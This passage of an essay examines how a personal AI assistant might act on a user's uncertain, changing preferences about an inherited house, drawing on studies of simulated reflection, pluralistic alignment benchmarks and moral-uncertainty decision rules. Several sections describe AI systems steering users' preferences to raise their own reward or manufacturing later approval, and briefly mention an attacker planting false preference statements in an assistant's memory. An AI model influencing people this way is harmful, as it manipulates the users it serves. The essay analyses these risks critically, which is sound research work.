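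In 45.3 per cent of these moments, the 62 users picked the direction the chatbot would have taken, so that is how often it would have guessed right if it had carried on without asking. The chatbot never revealed its preference, so users weren't accepting or rejecting its advice. When they chose differently, they turned to another neglected topic 46 per cent of the time, stayed with the one they had talked about most 42 per cent of the time, and otherwise ended the conversation.

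Users' reasons explain why the chatbot guessed badly. In one set of 19 moments that looked almost the same to the chatbot, users gave eight different kinds of reason, from enjoying talking about their feelings to having no idea. The most common reason overall, at 28 per cent, was that they had deliberately decided what mattered most. If Mara talks only about money, she may have made the same decision, or she may be avoiding the letters. An assistant that quietly changed the subject would treat both cases alike. Her explanation could be wrong too, since people often make up reasons for their behavior afterwards, but the assistant has no other way to get one.

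Tarvirdians and colleagues also found that users who continued moved away from their main topic 74 per cent of the time, which they attribute to the chatbot's observation. But the study had no group that went without the observation, and someone choosing at random among three topics would move away 67 per cent of the time.

### Can a language model reflect in someone's place?

If a language model could imitate Mara's reflection, her assistant could simulate it a thousand times, showing her the letters first in half the runs and the surveyor's report first in the other half, and count how often she reaches each conclusion. Every run could start from the same point, which the real Mara can't return to once she has begun reflecting.

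In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They gave six language models, including GPT-6 Sol, the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 real respondents. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

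Among real panelists who took a side, 57.0 per cent wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3 per cent after studying the materials, and 59.2 per cent after three days of deliberation. The six simulated panels started between 29 and 89 per cent, depending on the model, and finished between 31 and 49 per cent. Unlike the real panel, all six ended with a majority against resuming construction.

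The debate contributed little, since simulated citizens who never saw each other's arguments reached similar positions to those who did. In every model, fewer citizens changed sides in response to an argument labelled as another participant's than in response to an unlabelled one. When an argument was labelled as their own previous statement, 81 to 93 per cent followed it. The models' answers seem to have depended more on consistency with the transcript than on what the others had said.

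This was a hard test because each simulated citizen was based on only five facts, while Mara's assistant has years of her emails. The real deliberation was also much richer than the simulated one. The organizers didn't publish individual answers from the later surveys, so Jang and colleagues could compare only totals, which can stay the same even when many people change their minds in opposite directions.

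A separate survey of theirs, which used fuller profiles that included a written description of each person, produced a more worrying result for anyone who wants to measure spread. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for real people. A model that makes different people too similar may well make the possible versions of one person too similar. The assistant would then see a thousand simulated Maras agree and conclude that there was hardly any spread.

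The models in this study answered without step-by-step reasoning, but giving a simulated Mara longer to think may not help. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models' advice matches the values they say it should encourage. The models read thousands of personal dilemmas and, for each one, chose from ten values, such as security or achievement. They then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning, and another model judged which values it supported. A perfect match would score 1, and random answers about 0.3. GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered immediately and 0.422 when it reasoned first. Two small open models also did worse after reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four, improved slightly.

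This is only indirect evidence about simulated reflection, because it concerns the model's own values rather than a person's. The test also treats the model's first statement as the standard. If Mara says tonight that security matters most, thinks for a month and then acts on something else, we would usually say she had reflected, not failed to follow her values.

GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, while it was more likely to include security in both. A model might do the same when reasoning as Mara, and so give too little weight to her wish to be free of the house. To test this, researchers would need to have a model predict what particular people will conclude, and then let those people reflect.

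### How the helper shapes the answer

A real conversation with Mara avoids the problems of simulation but gives the assistant influence over her. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, or may have given in to social pressure, become tired or deferred to a confident speaker. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the change in the rating is the same in all these cases.

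They contrast AI systems that act as moral authorities with systems that ask questions and leave the reasoning to the user. The second kind leaves more to Mara, but its questions still steer her. "What would your grandmother say?" steers her toward candidate B, and "What would you do with the money?" toward A. Staying close to what she already thinks isn't neutral either. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite the worry that a personalized adviser will extrapolate too conservatively from a user's existing commitments and leave her less room to develop.

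An assistant can influence a person by accident, but training can also give it an incentive to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) replaces the usual fixed reward function with one that depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if the AI shows them to him, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more.

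Suppose developers score each action by what Bob wants at that moment. The AI then maximizes the sum of *r*(*a*ₜ; θₜ) over all time steps *t*, where *r* is the reward, *a*ₜ is the action, and θₜ is what Bob wants at step *t*. Showing him the first conspiracy theory loses 100 points, and showing him each later one earns 100. Over more than two steps, the AI scores highest by turning him into someone who wants conspiracy theories.

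Developers could instead score everything by Bob's initial preferences, θ₀. The AI would then not try to change his preferences, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would have kept him that way. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them when he signed up, even if he would later have questioned them.

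The same incentive appears in the house example. Suppose Mara's assistant can influence which candidate she becomes by choosing what she reads first, and that its score is her satisfaction at the end. It gets 10 if she becomes an A and sells, and 8 if she becomes a B and keeps the house or a C and rents it out. Because people who want to sell are easier to satisfy, the assistant has a reason to show her the surveyor's report first, and it can do this without telling her anything false.

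Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for an AI whose user's preferences can change. Each one either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or was too cautious to be practical. One cautious standard permits an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. For Mara, doing nothing means keeping the house. That is worth 8 to candidate B, while renting it out is worth 5 and selling it is worth −20. The assistant would therefore have to let the offer lapse, even though keeping the house is worth nothing to A or C.

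The mathematics alone can't identify the bad kind of influence, so someone has to judge which changes are improvements. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano practice that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers can stay the same, but most people would welcome the influence.

### Is later approval a good test?

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so developers should set limits on how they do it. One of its limits is reflective endorsement. Let τ be everything that happens up to some time *T*, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at that time. The proposal requires that

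D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the developers will accept. D is high if she would now prefer some other course that was readily available. The answer depends on when someone asks her. Mara might be relieved a week after a sale and regret it five years later. The proposal leaves open how to find out what she thinks at *T*, and which parts of the past should count as something that could have gone differently.

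An AI can pass this test by changing the person who judges it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She approves of the assistant's influence, but it would have horrified her at the start. The test doesn't settle what to do with the house either, because each candidate would approve of her own favourite option. If the assistant turns Mara into an A and then sells the house, D is close to zero.

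Supporters of the test can reply that it was not meant to be used alone. *Constructive Alignment* also limits how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. In a study of many people, a control group such as the one that watched the video can provide this baseline, but nobody can observe it for a single person. Choosing a baseline is also difficult. If it is no intervention, the limit would protect an addiction as well as a considered conviction. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges this and suggests that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor.

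The limit also compares averages. If the assistant sometimes pushes Mara firmly toward A and sometimes equally firmly toward B, her average preferences could be the same as if it had left her undecided. The comparison might then show no influence, even though the assistant decided the outcome each time.

A further rule forbids the AI to make a person's factual beliefs less accurate. This would stop the assistant from exaggerating the cost of a new roof, but not from choosing which true document Mara reads first. It would also allow Carlsmith's novel that turns readers into egoists. Under the proposal, an AI that is unsure what someone wants should also keep that person's options open. This doesn't prevent manufactured approval, but it limits the damage, since Mara can end a tenancy more easily than she can undo a sale.

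Even sincere approval is useful only if the assistant can recognize it. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) showed that an assistant with a long memory can't reliably use a statement's timing and source alone to tell a real change of mind from a convincing imitation planted by an attacker.

These replies make approval harder to manufacture, but none of them rules it out. Experimenters who test whether the order of the material changes people's conclusions could also ask how happy people are with those conclusions. If groups reached different conclusions and each was equally happy with its own, their approval wouldn't show which conclusion was better. Regret would be more informative, because an assistant that is trying to please Mara has a motive to produce her approval but not her regret. So if she looks back and wishes it had acted differently, it should take that seriously.

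## Does disagreement between people show what one person might want?

Mara's assistant can't watch her reflect for a month before it answers the buyer. But many other people have inherited houses and reached different conclusions about them. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who work on AI systems that serve people with different values, have developed ways to represent and measure such disagreement. Their results describe how people differ, and it is not obvious how much the assistant can infer about one person from those results.

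### Three targets

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three possible aims for a pluralistic model. The first is to present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. They call this Overton pluralism, after a political science term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. The second aim is to be steerable, giving the answer that follows from whatever outlook someone specifies. The third is to give each answer as often as people in a particular population do.

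| Target | What Mara's assistant would do about the offer |
|---|---|
| Range of answers | Tell her that reasonable people sell, rent out or keep such a house, and explain why |
| Steerable | Given the outlook "family comes first", refuse the offer for family reasons |
| Matching distribution | Sell for 55 of every 100 heirs like her, keep the house for 30 and rent it out for 15 |

Matching a distribution is useful for simulating a survey, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues had in mind. An assistant that acts for one person would be choosing at random, and Mara would have a 55 per cent chance of losing the house whatever her outlook. Steering works well if somebody knows her outlook, but the assistant is unsure of it. Presenting the range suits advice, but it doesn't settle which email to send.

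### How well do models meet these targets?

Researchers have tested the range least. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys work published up to October 2026. Among papers that named both a target and a group of people to compare with, it lists 18 entries for matching a distribution, 16 for steering and 4 for the range.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of people's differing views on a question a model's answer represents. They surveyed 1,208 Americans using 60 questions, from gun control to whether soulmates are real. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. A model covered a group's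 view if the group rated its answer at least 4 on average, and the model's score was the share of views it covered.

The eight models averaged 0.39, whereas covering exactly one view per question would have scored 0.17. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. On gun control, seven of the eight models satisfied none of the six groups. At least some of those seven answers very likely mentioned stricter laws or gun owners' rights, so people who hold a view probably don't feel represented by a few lines about it in a balanced summary.

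The score also depends on how finely the researchers divide people. Their question about defunding the police produced 17 groups. Views often overlap between groups, since participants across all the questions approved of about half the statements they saw from outside their own group. No short answer could satisfy all 17 groups, so a perfect score is probably not a sensible goal.

Three models from the second half of 2025 had mixed results when Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions. On these predictions, Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, while the eight older models scored between 0.20 and 0.33. Developers can also train directly for a range of views, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model.

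*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compares models' answers with the separate claims that people made in real discussions. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), a model judges which opinions each answer expresses, so this test measures whether an answer mentions a view, not whether anyone feels represented. It found that models covered fewer views once they knew what the user believed. That is worrying for a personal assistant, which knows a lot about its user's beliefs. If Mara's emails mostly complain about the house, her assistant may leave out the reasons for keeping it.

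*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can be steered to answer as a particular community would. It uses 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as one for parents and one for people who don't want children. The researchers showed 13 models how a community answers questions, then asked the models to pick that community's answer to new ones. The best models chose correctly about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for human experts. GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the answer key, so the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4o.

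Steering a model toward an outlook can also change its answers a lot without making them represent that outlook faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether steering brings the model's answers closer to those of people who hold the outlook, and including questions on which groups hardly differ. If the assistant, steered toward "family comes first", stopped considering the price of the house, that would be a caricature, because family-minded heirs who sell also want the full price.

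*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's answers in 20 datasets. A model scores 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 if it does no better than assuming every answer is equally common. Suppose 55 per cent of heirs sell, 30 per cent keep and 15 per cent rent out, and a model predicts 70, 20 and 10. Its error is half the sum of the differences, or (15 + 10 + 5) / 2 = 15 points. Assuming equal shares would give an error of 21.7 points. In a slightly simplified version of the benchmark's formula, the model scores 100 × (1 − 15 / 21.7), or about 31.

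The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them on questions that divided people, which probably include what to do with an inherited house. The models were particularly poor at predicting the answers of specific demographic groups, especially religious and ideological ones. Scores rose with model size and were closely correlated with performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so current models may well do better. But if the assistant uses a language model to predict what people like Mara want, it should treat the prediction as a rough estimate.

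### From a population to one person

Suppose 60 per cent of people who inherit a house want to sell it after a month's thought, and the rest want to keep it. If the assistant knows nothing else about an heir, it can reasonably be 60 per cent confident that she will want to sell. But the split doesn't show whether each heir is certain or torn. Similarly, the output of a reward model fitted to several people's judgments doesn't show whether those people disagreed with each other or were each undecided.

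An heir who is certain could settle the matter by answering one question, but an heir who is torn might not have an answer. Real populations probably include both kinds of people, since *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* notes that values vary within individuals as well as between them.

Population data can still supply a starting estimate, which the assistant corrects as it learns about Mara. Suppose that 66 per cent of all heirs end up like candidate A, 16 per cent like B and 18 per cent like C. The assistant then notices two things in her records:

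- Mara has asked what it would cost to repair the roof. Of heirs who end up like A, 40 per cent ask this, compared with 60 per cent for B and 80 per cent for C.
- She has twice put off clearing the attic. The figures for this are 40 per cent for A, 60 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C, whose heirs want the rooms ready for a tenant.

After each observation, the assistant multiplies its credence in each candidate by how common the observed behavior is under that candidate, then rescales the products to add up to 1. For A, the product is 0.66 × 0.4 = 0.264. The three products add up to 0.504, so A's new credence is 0.264 / 0.504, or about 0.52.

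| What the assistant knows | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara is an heir | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| She asked about the roof | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| She also put off clearing the attic | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The last row gives the credences in the house example. Each observation is modest evidence, but together they nearly double the credence in B and reduce the mean for selling from 4.1 to 0.1. The calculation assumes that the two behaviors are independent under each candidate. If Mara put off clearing the attic because she was waiting for the roofer, the assistant has partly counted the same fact twice.

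The starting estimate can mislead the assistant if it comes from the wrong group. Wu and Bodhwani describe a model that matches a whole population perfectly but is badly wrong about both halves of it. Suppose half of all heirs grew up in the house they inherit, and 80 per cent of those heirs keep it, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A model that swaps these two figures still predicts correctly that half of all heirs keep the house. But for an heir who grew up there, it would give the assistant a starting estimate of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

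Narrower groups help only up to a point, because each added trait leaves fewer people to learn from, and people who share all the traits still differ. Wu and Bodhwani regard a person's recorded judgments as stronger evidence of that person's preferences than labels such as age or nationality. Mara's question about the roof is indirect evidence of this kind.

It is harder to estimate what Mara would want on reflection, because ordinary surveys, like reward models, record what people say now. The traits she shares with other heirs, such as her age, job and city, may matter little to what she would want after a year of thought. She could share every recorded trait with people who sell and still end up agreeing with her grandmother.

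Other people's reflective views would be good evidence about Mara's if reflection led everyone to the same view. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that disagreements are misunderstandings that people's better selves would resolve. If they are right, people will still disagree after reflection, and the assistant needs to know which of them Mara resembles.

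### What exactly does the assistant not know?

A single credence doesn't show what evidence it is based on. In *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, presented in October 2026, An, Xuan and colleagues consider assistants that offer help unasked. Their example is a home assistant that might adjust the lights or close the blinds. It could give the same probability to two predictions, one based on a long record of this user's choices and the other on what most people do. An and colleagues say it might simply act on the first prediction but only make a suggestion based on the second.

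They also match the assistant's response to what it doesn't know. The last column applies their scheme to Mara.

| What is uncertain | Home assistant | Mara's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The person's general preference, because the estimate comes from other people | Ask whether she usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches her desk | Ask whether she usually keeps things that belonged to her family |
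| The present situation | Ask whether she is working at her screen now | Ask whether she needs money this year |
| A fact that a better reading would settle | Wait for the sensor | Wait for the surveyor's report |
| Nothing that more data would settle, because her choices really do vary | Stop asking, and alternate between acceptable options or pick the one that is easiest to undo | Stop looking for a hidden preference, and choose something she can reverse |

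An and colleagues offer this as a proposal and report no experiments with users. It also suits household choices better than Mara's decision. Waiting does little harm when the question is about blinds, but Mara's buyer wants an answer tonight. A home assistant can watch someone choose hundreds of times before it concludes that she has no fixed preference. Mara will inherit this house only once, so her assistant can't learn from repeated choices that the last row applies to her.

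The assistant could also follow another of their suggestions and explain what its prediction is based on, instead of reporting how confident it is. If it told Mara that it had based its prediction that she would sell mainly on what most heirs do, she could reply that she isn't like most heirs. She couldn't correct it in this way if it told her only "55 per cent".

### When several people have a stake

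Suppose Mara's sister owns half the house, and the assistant is certain that Mara is an A and her sister is a B. If it averages their utilities, selling scores −5, renting out scores 5.5 and keeping scores 4. It would get the same averages if Mara were the sole owner and it gave A and B a credence of 0.5 each.

These two situations call for different responses. If Mara is the sole owner, a good question could reveal which candidate is right, and the assistant could then choose an option worth 10 or 8 to her instead of 5.5. If the sisters own the house together, the assistant already knows what each of them wants, so asking about their preferences would only annoy them. They need a fair way to decide. An assistant that stored only the averages might keep asking questions when it should tell the sisters that they disagree. It might also treat the disagreement as uncertainty about what Mara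 wants and find a tenant without telling either sister that this was a compromise.

An and colleagues therefore want assistants to represent each person's preferences separately from the procedure for reconciling them. If one person's preference is missing, the assistant can ask that person. If preferences conflict, it can point this out, suggest a compromise that is easy to reverse, or follow a rule the household agreed on earlier. If it doesn't know who will be affected, it may have to wait until it finds out. They also warn against treating the person the assistant observes most as typical of the group. That is a real risk here because the assistant has years of Mara's emails and perhaps none of her sister's.

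Leibo and colleagues give a more general reason for keeping the procedure separate. They argue that societies hold together because their members have ways of resolving conflicts, even though they don't share goals. If this also applies to families, the assistant shouldn't search for a hidden goal that both sisters share. It may need a vote or a bargain instead.

### Does a range of answers leave the person without help?

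Sorensen and colleagues recommend the range for advice partly because models often give confident but inconsistent advice, which affects what people decide. If Mara had asked twice and been told "sell" once and "keep" once, she would have been better off hearing the case for both the first time. Training already seems to have moved models in this direction. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that trained models tend to give one longer answer that combines what an untrained model would spread over several attempts.

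But Mara told the assistant to deal with the offer. If it replies that some heirs sell, some find a tenant and some keep the house, she has learned almost nothing and the buyer is still waiting. Kazeev and Phan think that pluralism is dangerous as an AI's main directive. They would make the objective competence, including solving the user's problem, and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how the AI may pursue it. They point out that an AI can always stay within the limits by refusing a request, but then it fails at the objective. Similarly, an AI that only lists opinions may stay within the limits but does little to solve the user's problem.

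Kazeev and Phan's argument still doesn't imply that the assistant should choose for Mara. They leave room for pluralism where legitimate values conflict, and selling a family house is a clear example of such a conflict.

A list can also mislead. Sorensen and colleagues worry about false balance, where a weak view appears as strong as a well-supported one. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a discussion, so the same view might appear twice under different names. As one remedy, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. But this can distort a personal decision. If Mara hears that two-thirds of heirs end up wanting to sell, the figure may push her toward selling, although she learns little about herself from it.

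The complaint is valid for lists of what people in general think. A range of what Mara herself might want is more useful, especially with a recommendation. The assistant could propose finding a tenant and explain that she could probably live with this however she ends up feeling. It could add that large debts would be a reason to sell, and that she should refuse the offer if losing the house would feel like losing part of her family. She can read that in a minute and correct any wrong guesses about her before the assistant writes to the buyer.

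## How should the AI choose when the candidates conflict?

Suppose Mara is on an overnight flight when the buyer's deadline runs out, so the assistant can't show her a recommendation first. It has to sell, look for a tenant or leave the house as it is, even though its three candidates conflict on which is best.

Since the 1970s, philosophers have worked on a similar problem called moral uncertainty, in which a person knows the facts but not which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. In the book's framework, each theory assigns each option a degree of choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. A rule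 then combines these values with Alice's credence in each theory.

Mara's assistant can apply the same rules by replacing the theories with its candidates and choiceworthiness with the candidates' utilities. The arithmetic stays the same, but some of the arguments for and against the rules change.

### From moral theories to later selves

Moral theories may have no common unit. For example, a theory that absolutely forbids lying and one that adds up welfare don't obviously measure the same thing. Mara's candidates are all versions of one woman, with the same body, friends and bank account, so comparing them makes more sense. The AI can ask whether she would mind losing the house under B more than being stuck with it under A.

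Fairness also matters less, because if Mara turns out to be an A, there will never be a B whom the assistant treated unfairly. This weakens the case for rules that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, as a fair vote does for citizens. Proportional influence is easier to defend if A and B are both parts of Mara tonight, as Kulveit and Hadshar's picture suggests, because both parts are then affected by the result.

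Finally, the assistant can influence which candidate Mara becomes, just as the AI that showed Bob conspiracy theories influenced who he became. Alice's case is different because her choice of dinner can't make a moral theory true.

### Choosing by likelihood or rank

The simplest rule is to act on the likeliest candidate. For Mara, that is candidate A, so the assistant sells. But this rule's answer depends on how the assistant divides up the candidates. Suppose it splits A into a Mara who wants money to travel (0.20), one who hates maintenance (0.20) and one who wants to put her grief behind her (0.15). All three would sell, but B, at 0.30, is now the likeliest single candidate, so the assistant refuses the offer even though it has learned nothing new about Mara.

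The assistant could instead pick the option that is most likely to be best. Selling has a 55 per cent chance of being best however finely the assistant divides A. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives an example in which this rule and following the likeliest theory lead to different choices. Kira is choosing dinner. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, which favors the pork pie. She has a credence of 0.3 in a view that counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, and 0.2 in an absolute ban on pork. Both permit linguine with clams. Her remaining 0.1 is in a view that counts all animals and permits only the lentil curry. The likeliest theory favors the pie, but the linguine is more likely to be permissible, with a total credence of 0.5.

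Neither rule depends on how good an option is when it isn't the best. MacAskill and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a judge who is almost sure that a defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside threatens to riot unless she convicts him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

| Judge's credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
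| 0.34 | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 0.31 | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

She would convict under both rules, although a retrial is almost as likely to be best and is certain to be at least second best. When theories only rank the options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a Borda count weighted by credence. An option gets one point for each option below it in a theory's ranking, and the judge averages these points across theories. A retrial scores 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

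In the house example, renting out resembles the retrial, because it is at least second best under every candidate. But the Borda count still favors selling:

- Sell: 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.25
- Rent out: 0.55 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.15
- Keep: 0.55 × 0 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.60

B's regret counts only as ranking selling last, however strong the regret is, just as in the reward model trained on such heirs. Selling therefore beats renting out whenever the credence in A is above one half.

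The Borda count also depends on how the assistant lists the options, as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a second tenant applies who is slightly worse than the first under every candidate. The first tenant now gets an extra point under every candidate, while selling gets one only under A. The scores become 2.15 for the first tenant and 1.80 for selling, so the assistant rents the house out instead of selling it because of an application it will reject.

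An assistant that has only the candidates' rankings of the options may have to accept such results. But Mara's assistant also has an estimate of how bad the sale would be under B, and ignoring that estimate would be strange.

### Averaging across candidates

Expected choiceworthiness uses the estimate. It is an option's average choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by the credence in each. For Mara, renting out scores 6.0 and selling scores 0.1, so renting out wins. MacAskill and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever the theories provide enough information to calculate it.

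This requires two kinds of comparison. First, the assistant must be able to compare the sizes of the gaps between options within each candidate, which it can do by considering gambles. Under B, selling the house scores −20, renting it out 5 and keeping it 8. These scores imply that someone with B's preferences would be indifferent between renting it out for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of keeping it and an 11 per cent chance of selling it. If they would take the gamble only at better odds, renting out should score higher than 5.

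Mara's choices between gambles can't show whether a point under B is worth as much as a point under A, because multiplying all of B's utilities by ten wouldn't change any choice she would make under B. To compare the two, the assistant needs something that matters about equally under every candidate, such as avoiding a week of flu. If Mara would endure about three times as many weeks of flu to prevent a sale under B as she would to get one under A, that supports the table's scale. Money is a worse yardstick because an extra $1,000 would matter more to Mara if she cared mainly about income.

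Any such estimate will be rough, but in this case a rough one is enough. Suppose each of B's points is really worth *k* points on the scale that A and C share. The means are then:

- Sell: 6.1 − 6*k*
- Rent out: 4.5 + 1.5*k*
- Keep: 2.4*k*

Renting out has the best mean for every *k* between about 0.21 and 5. The assistant could be wrong about *k* by a factor of four in either direction and still make the same choice, so it doesn't need an exact theory of how to compare Mara's possible selves. If the best option had changed between *k* = 0.9 and *k* = 1.1, the assistant would have much less reason to trust the average.

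When theories imply how much better one option is than another, but their utilities aren't on a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues would rescale the utilities so that they have the same variance across the options under every theory. For each candidate, the assistant subtracts the average utility of the three options from each option's utility, then divides by the standard deviation.

| Option | A (0.55) | B (0.30) | C (0.15) | Weighted average |
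|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 1.14 | −1.41 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Rent out | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| Keep | −1.30 | 0.82 | −1.22 | −0.65 |

Renting out wins again, but by a smaller margin. B's utilities originally had a standard deviation of 12.6, compared with 4.1 for A, so rescaling cut B's influence relative to A's by about two-thirds. That is reasonable if B's numbers are large only because of how the assistant wrote them down, but a mistake if the house really would matter three times as much to Mara under B.

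Equal variance also makes the choice depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose a developer also offers to buy the house, for a little less than the first buyer, and would knock it down. Accepting is worth 9 under A, −100 under B and 3 under C, so it is worse than the original sale under all three. But the −100 increases B's variance, so rescaling shrinks B's gap between selling and renting out. Selling now leads renting out by 0.18, and the assistant sells to the first buyer only because the developer also made an offer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest leaving out of the variance calculation any option that is worse than some other option under every candidate. This restores the original answer here, but it doesn't help when the added option is one candidate's favourite and has no chance of winning.

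The developer doesn't affect a plain average, so the assistant has a good reason to try to find a rough common scale before it falls back on equal variance.

### A bargain between candidates

Another way to avoid a common scale is to imagine a negotiator for each candidate and ask what deal they would reach. The deal depends on what happens if they fail to agree. One natural fallback is a lottery in which each candidate's chance of getting its favourite option equals the AI's credence in that candidate. Under this lottery, Mara's assistant would sell the house with probability 0.55, keep it with probability 0.30 and rent it out with probability 0.15.

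A's negotiator expects 0.55 × 10 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × 6 = 6.4 from the lottery. Renting out would give only 6, so she turns it down. She would accept a deal that mixed renting out with a chance *p* of selling if 6 + 4*p* ≥ 6.4, so *p* must be at least 10 per cent. B's negotiator expects −7.85 from the lottery and would accept almost any deal. She expects 2.5 from one with a 10 per cent chance of sale.

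Many deals satisfy both of them, and C's negotiator too. To choose one, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It picks the option or lottery that maximizes

∏ (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)^*p*ᵢ

where *u*ᵢ is what candidate *i* gets from the deal, *d*ᵢ is what it gets from the fallback, and *p*ᵢ is its credence. Multiplying one candidate's utilities by ten multiplies the product by the same amount for every deal, so the choice of units makes no difference. Splitting a candidate into identical copies makes no difference either.

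The choice of fallback matters a great deal, however.

| If the negotiators fail to agree | A, B and C get | Outcome of the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant holds the lottery | 6.4, −7.85, 3.4 | Rent out, with a 36% chance of selling instead |
| Each gets its own worst result | 0, −20, 0 | Rent out |
| The house stays as it is | 0, 8, 0 | Keep |

In the last row, the fallback is already B's favourite outcome, so B's negotiator rejects every change. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider versions of all three fallbacks and find no clear reason to prefer one. When real people negotiate, the fallback is what would happen without a deal. Imaginary negotiators have no such fallback, so the assistant has to choose one, and in this case that choice determines what happens to the house.

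The 36 per cent chance of a sale is also hard to defend to Mara. It comes from B's weak bargaining position, since the lottery could turn out so badly for B. A gamble also isn't much of a compromise for her, because she will land to find either a tenant or a sale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same objection with a donor who is unsure whether to give to poverty relief or animal welfare. Under the Nash rule, he can split his money in proportion to his credences, but he can equally well toss a weighted coin and give everything to one cause. People who want to split their donations usually don't want to toss the coin. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like proportional splitting. Mara's assistant could divide the rent this way, but it can't divide the choice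 between letting and selling.

Newberry and Ord's moral parliament makes better use of the coin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the assistant's credence in it, so Mara's parliament has 55 for A, 30 for B and 15 for C. The delegates can trade votes and propose new options. They negotiate in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but the assistant actually chooses the option with the most votes.

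The false belief gives the majority a reason to compromise. If all the delegates vote for their favourites, A's party expects 6.4. Moving one vote from selling to renting out lowers the expected score of A's party by 0.04 and raises that of B's party by 0.25. Moving one from keeping to renting out lowers the expected score of B's party by 0.03 and raises that of A's party by 0.06. Both parties therefore benefit if each moves one vote to renting out in exchange for the other doing the same. After 30 of these exchanges, renting out has 75 votes and selling 25, and A's party expects 7.0. The assistant counts the votes and rents the house out. In an ordinary majority vote, A's 55 delegates would have sold it without negotiating.

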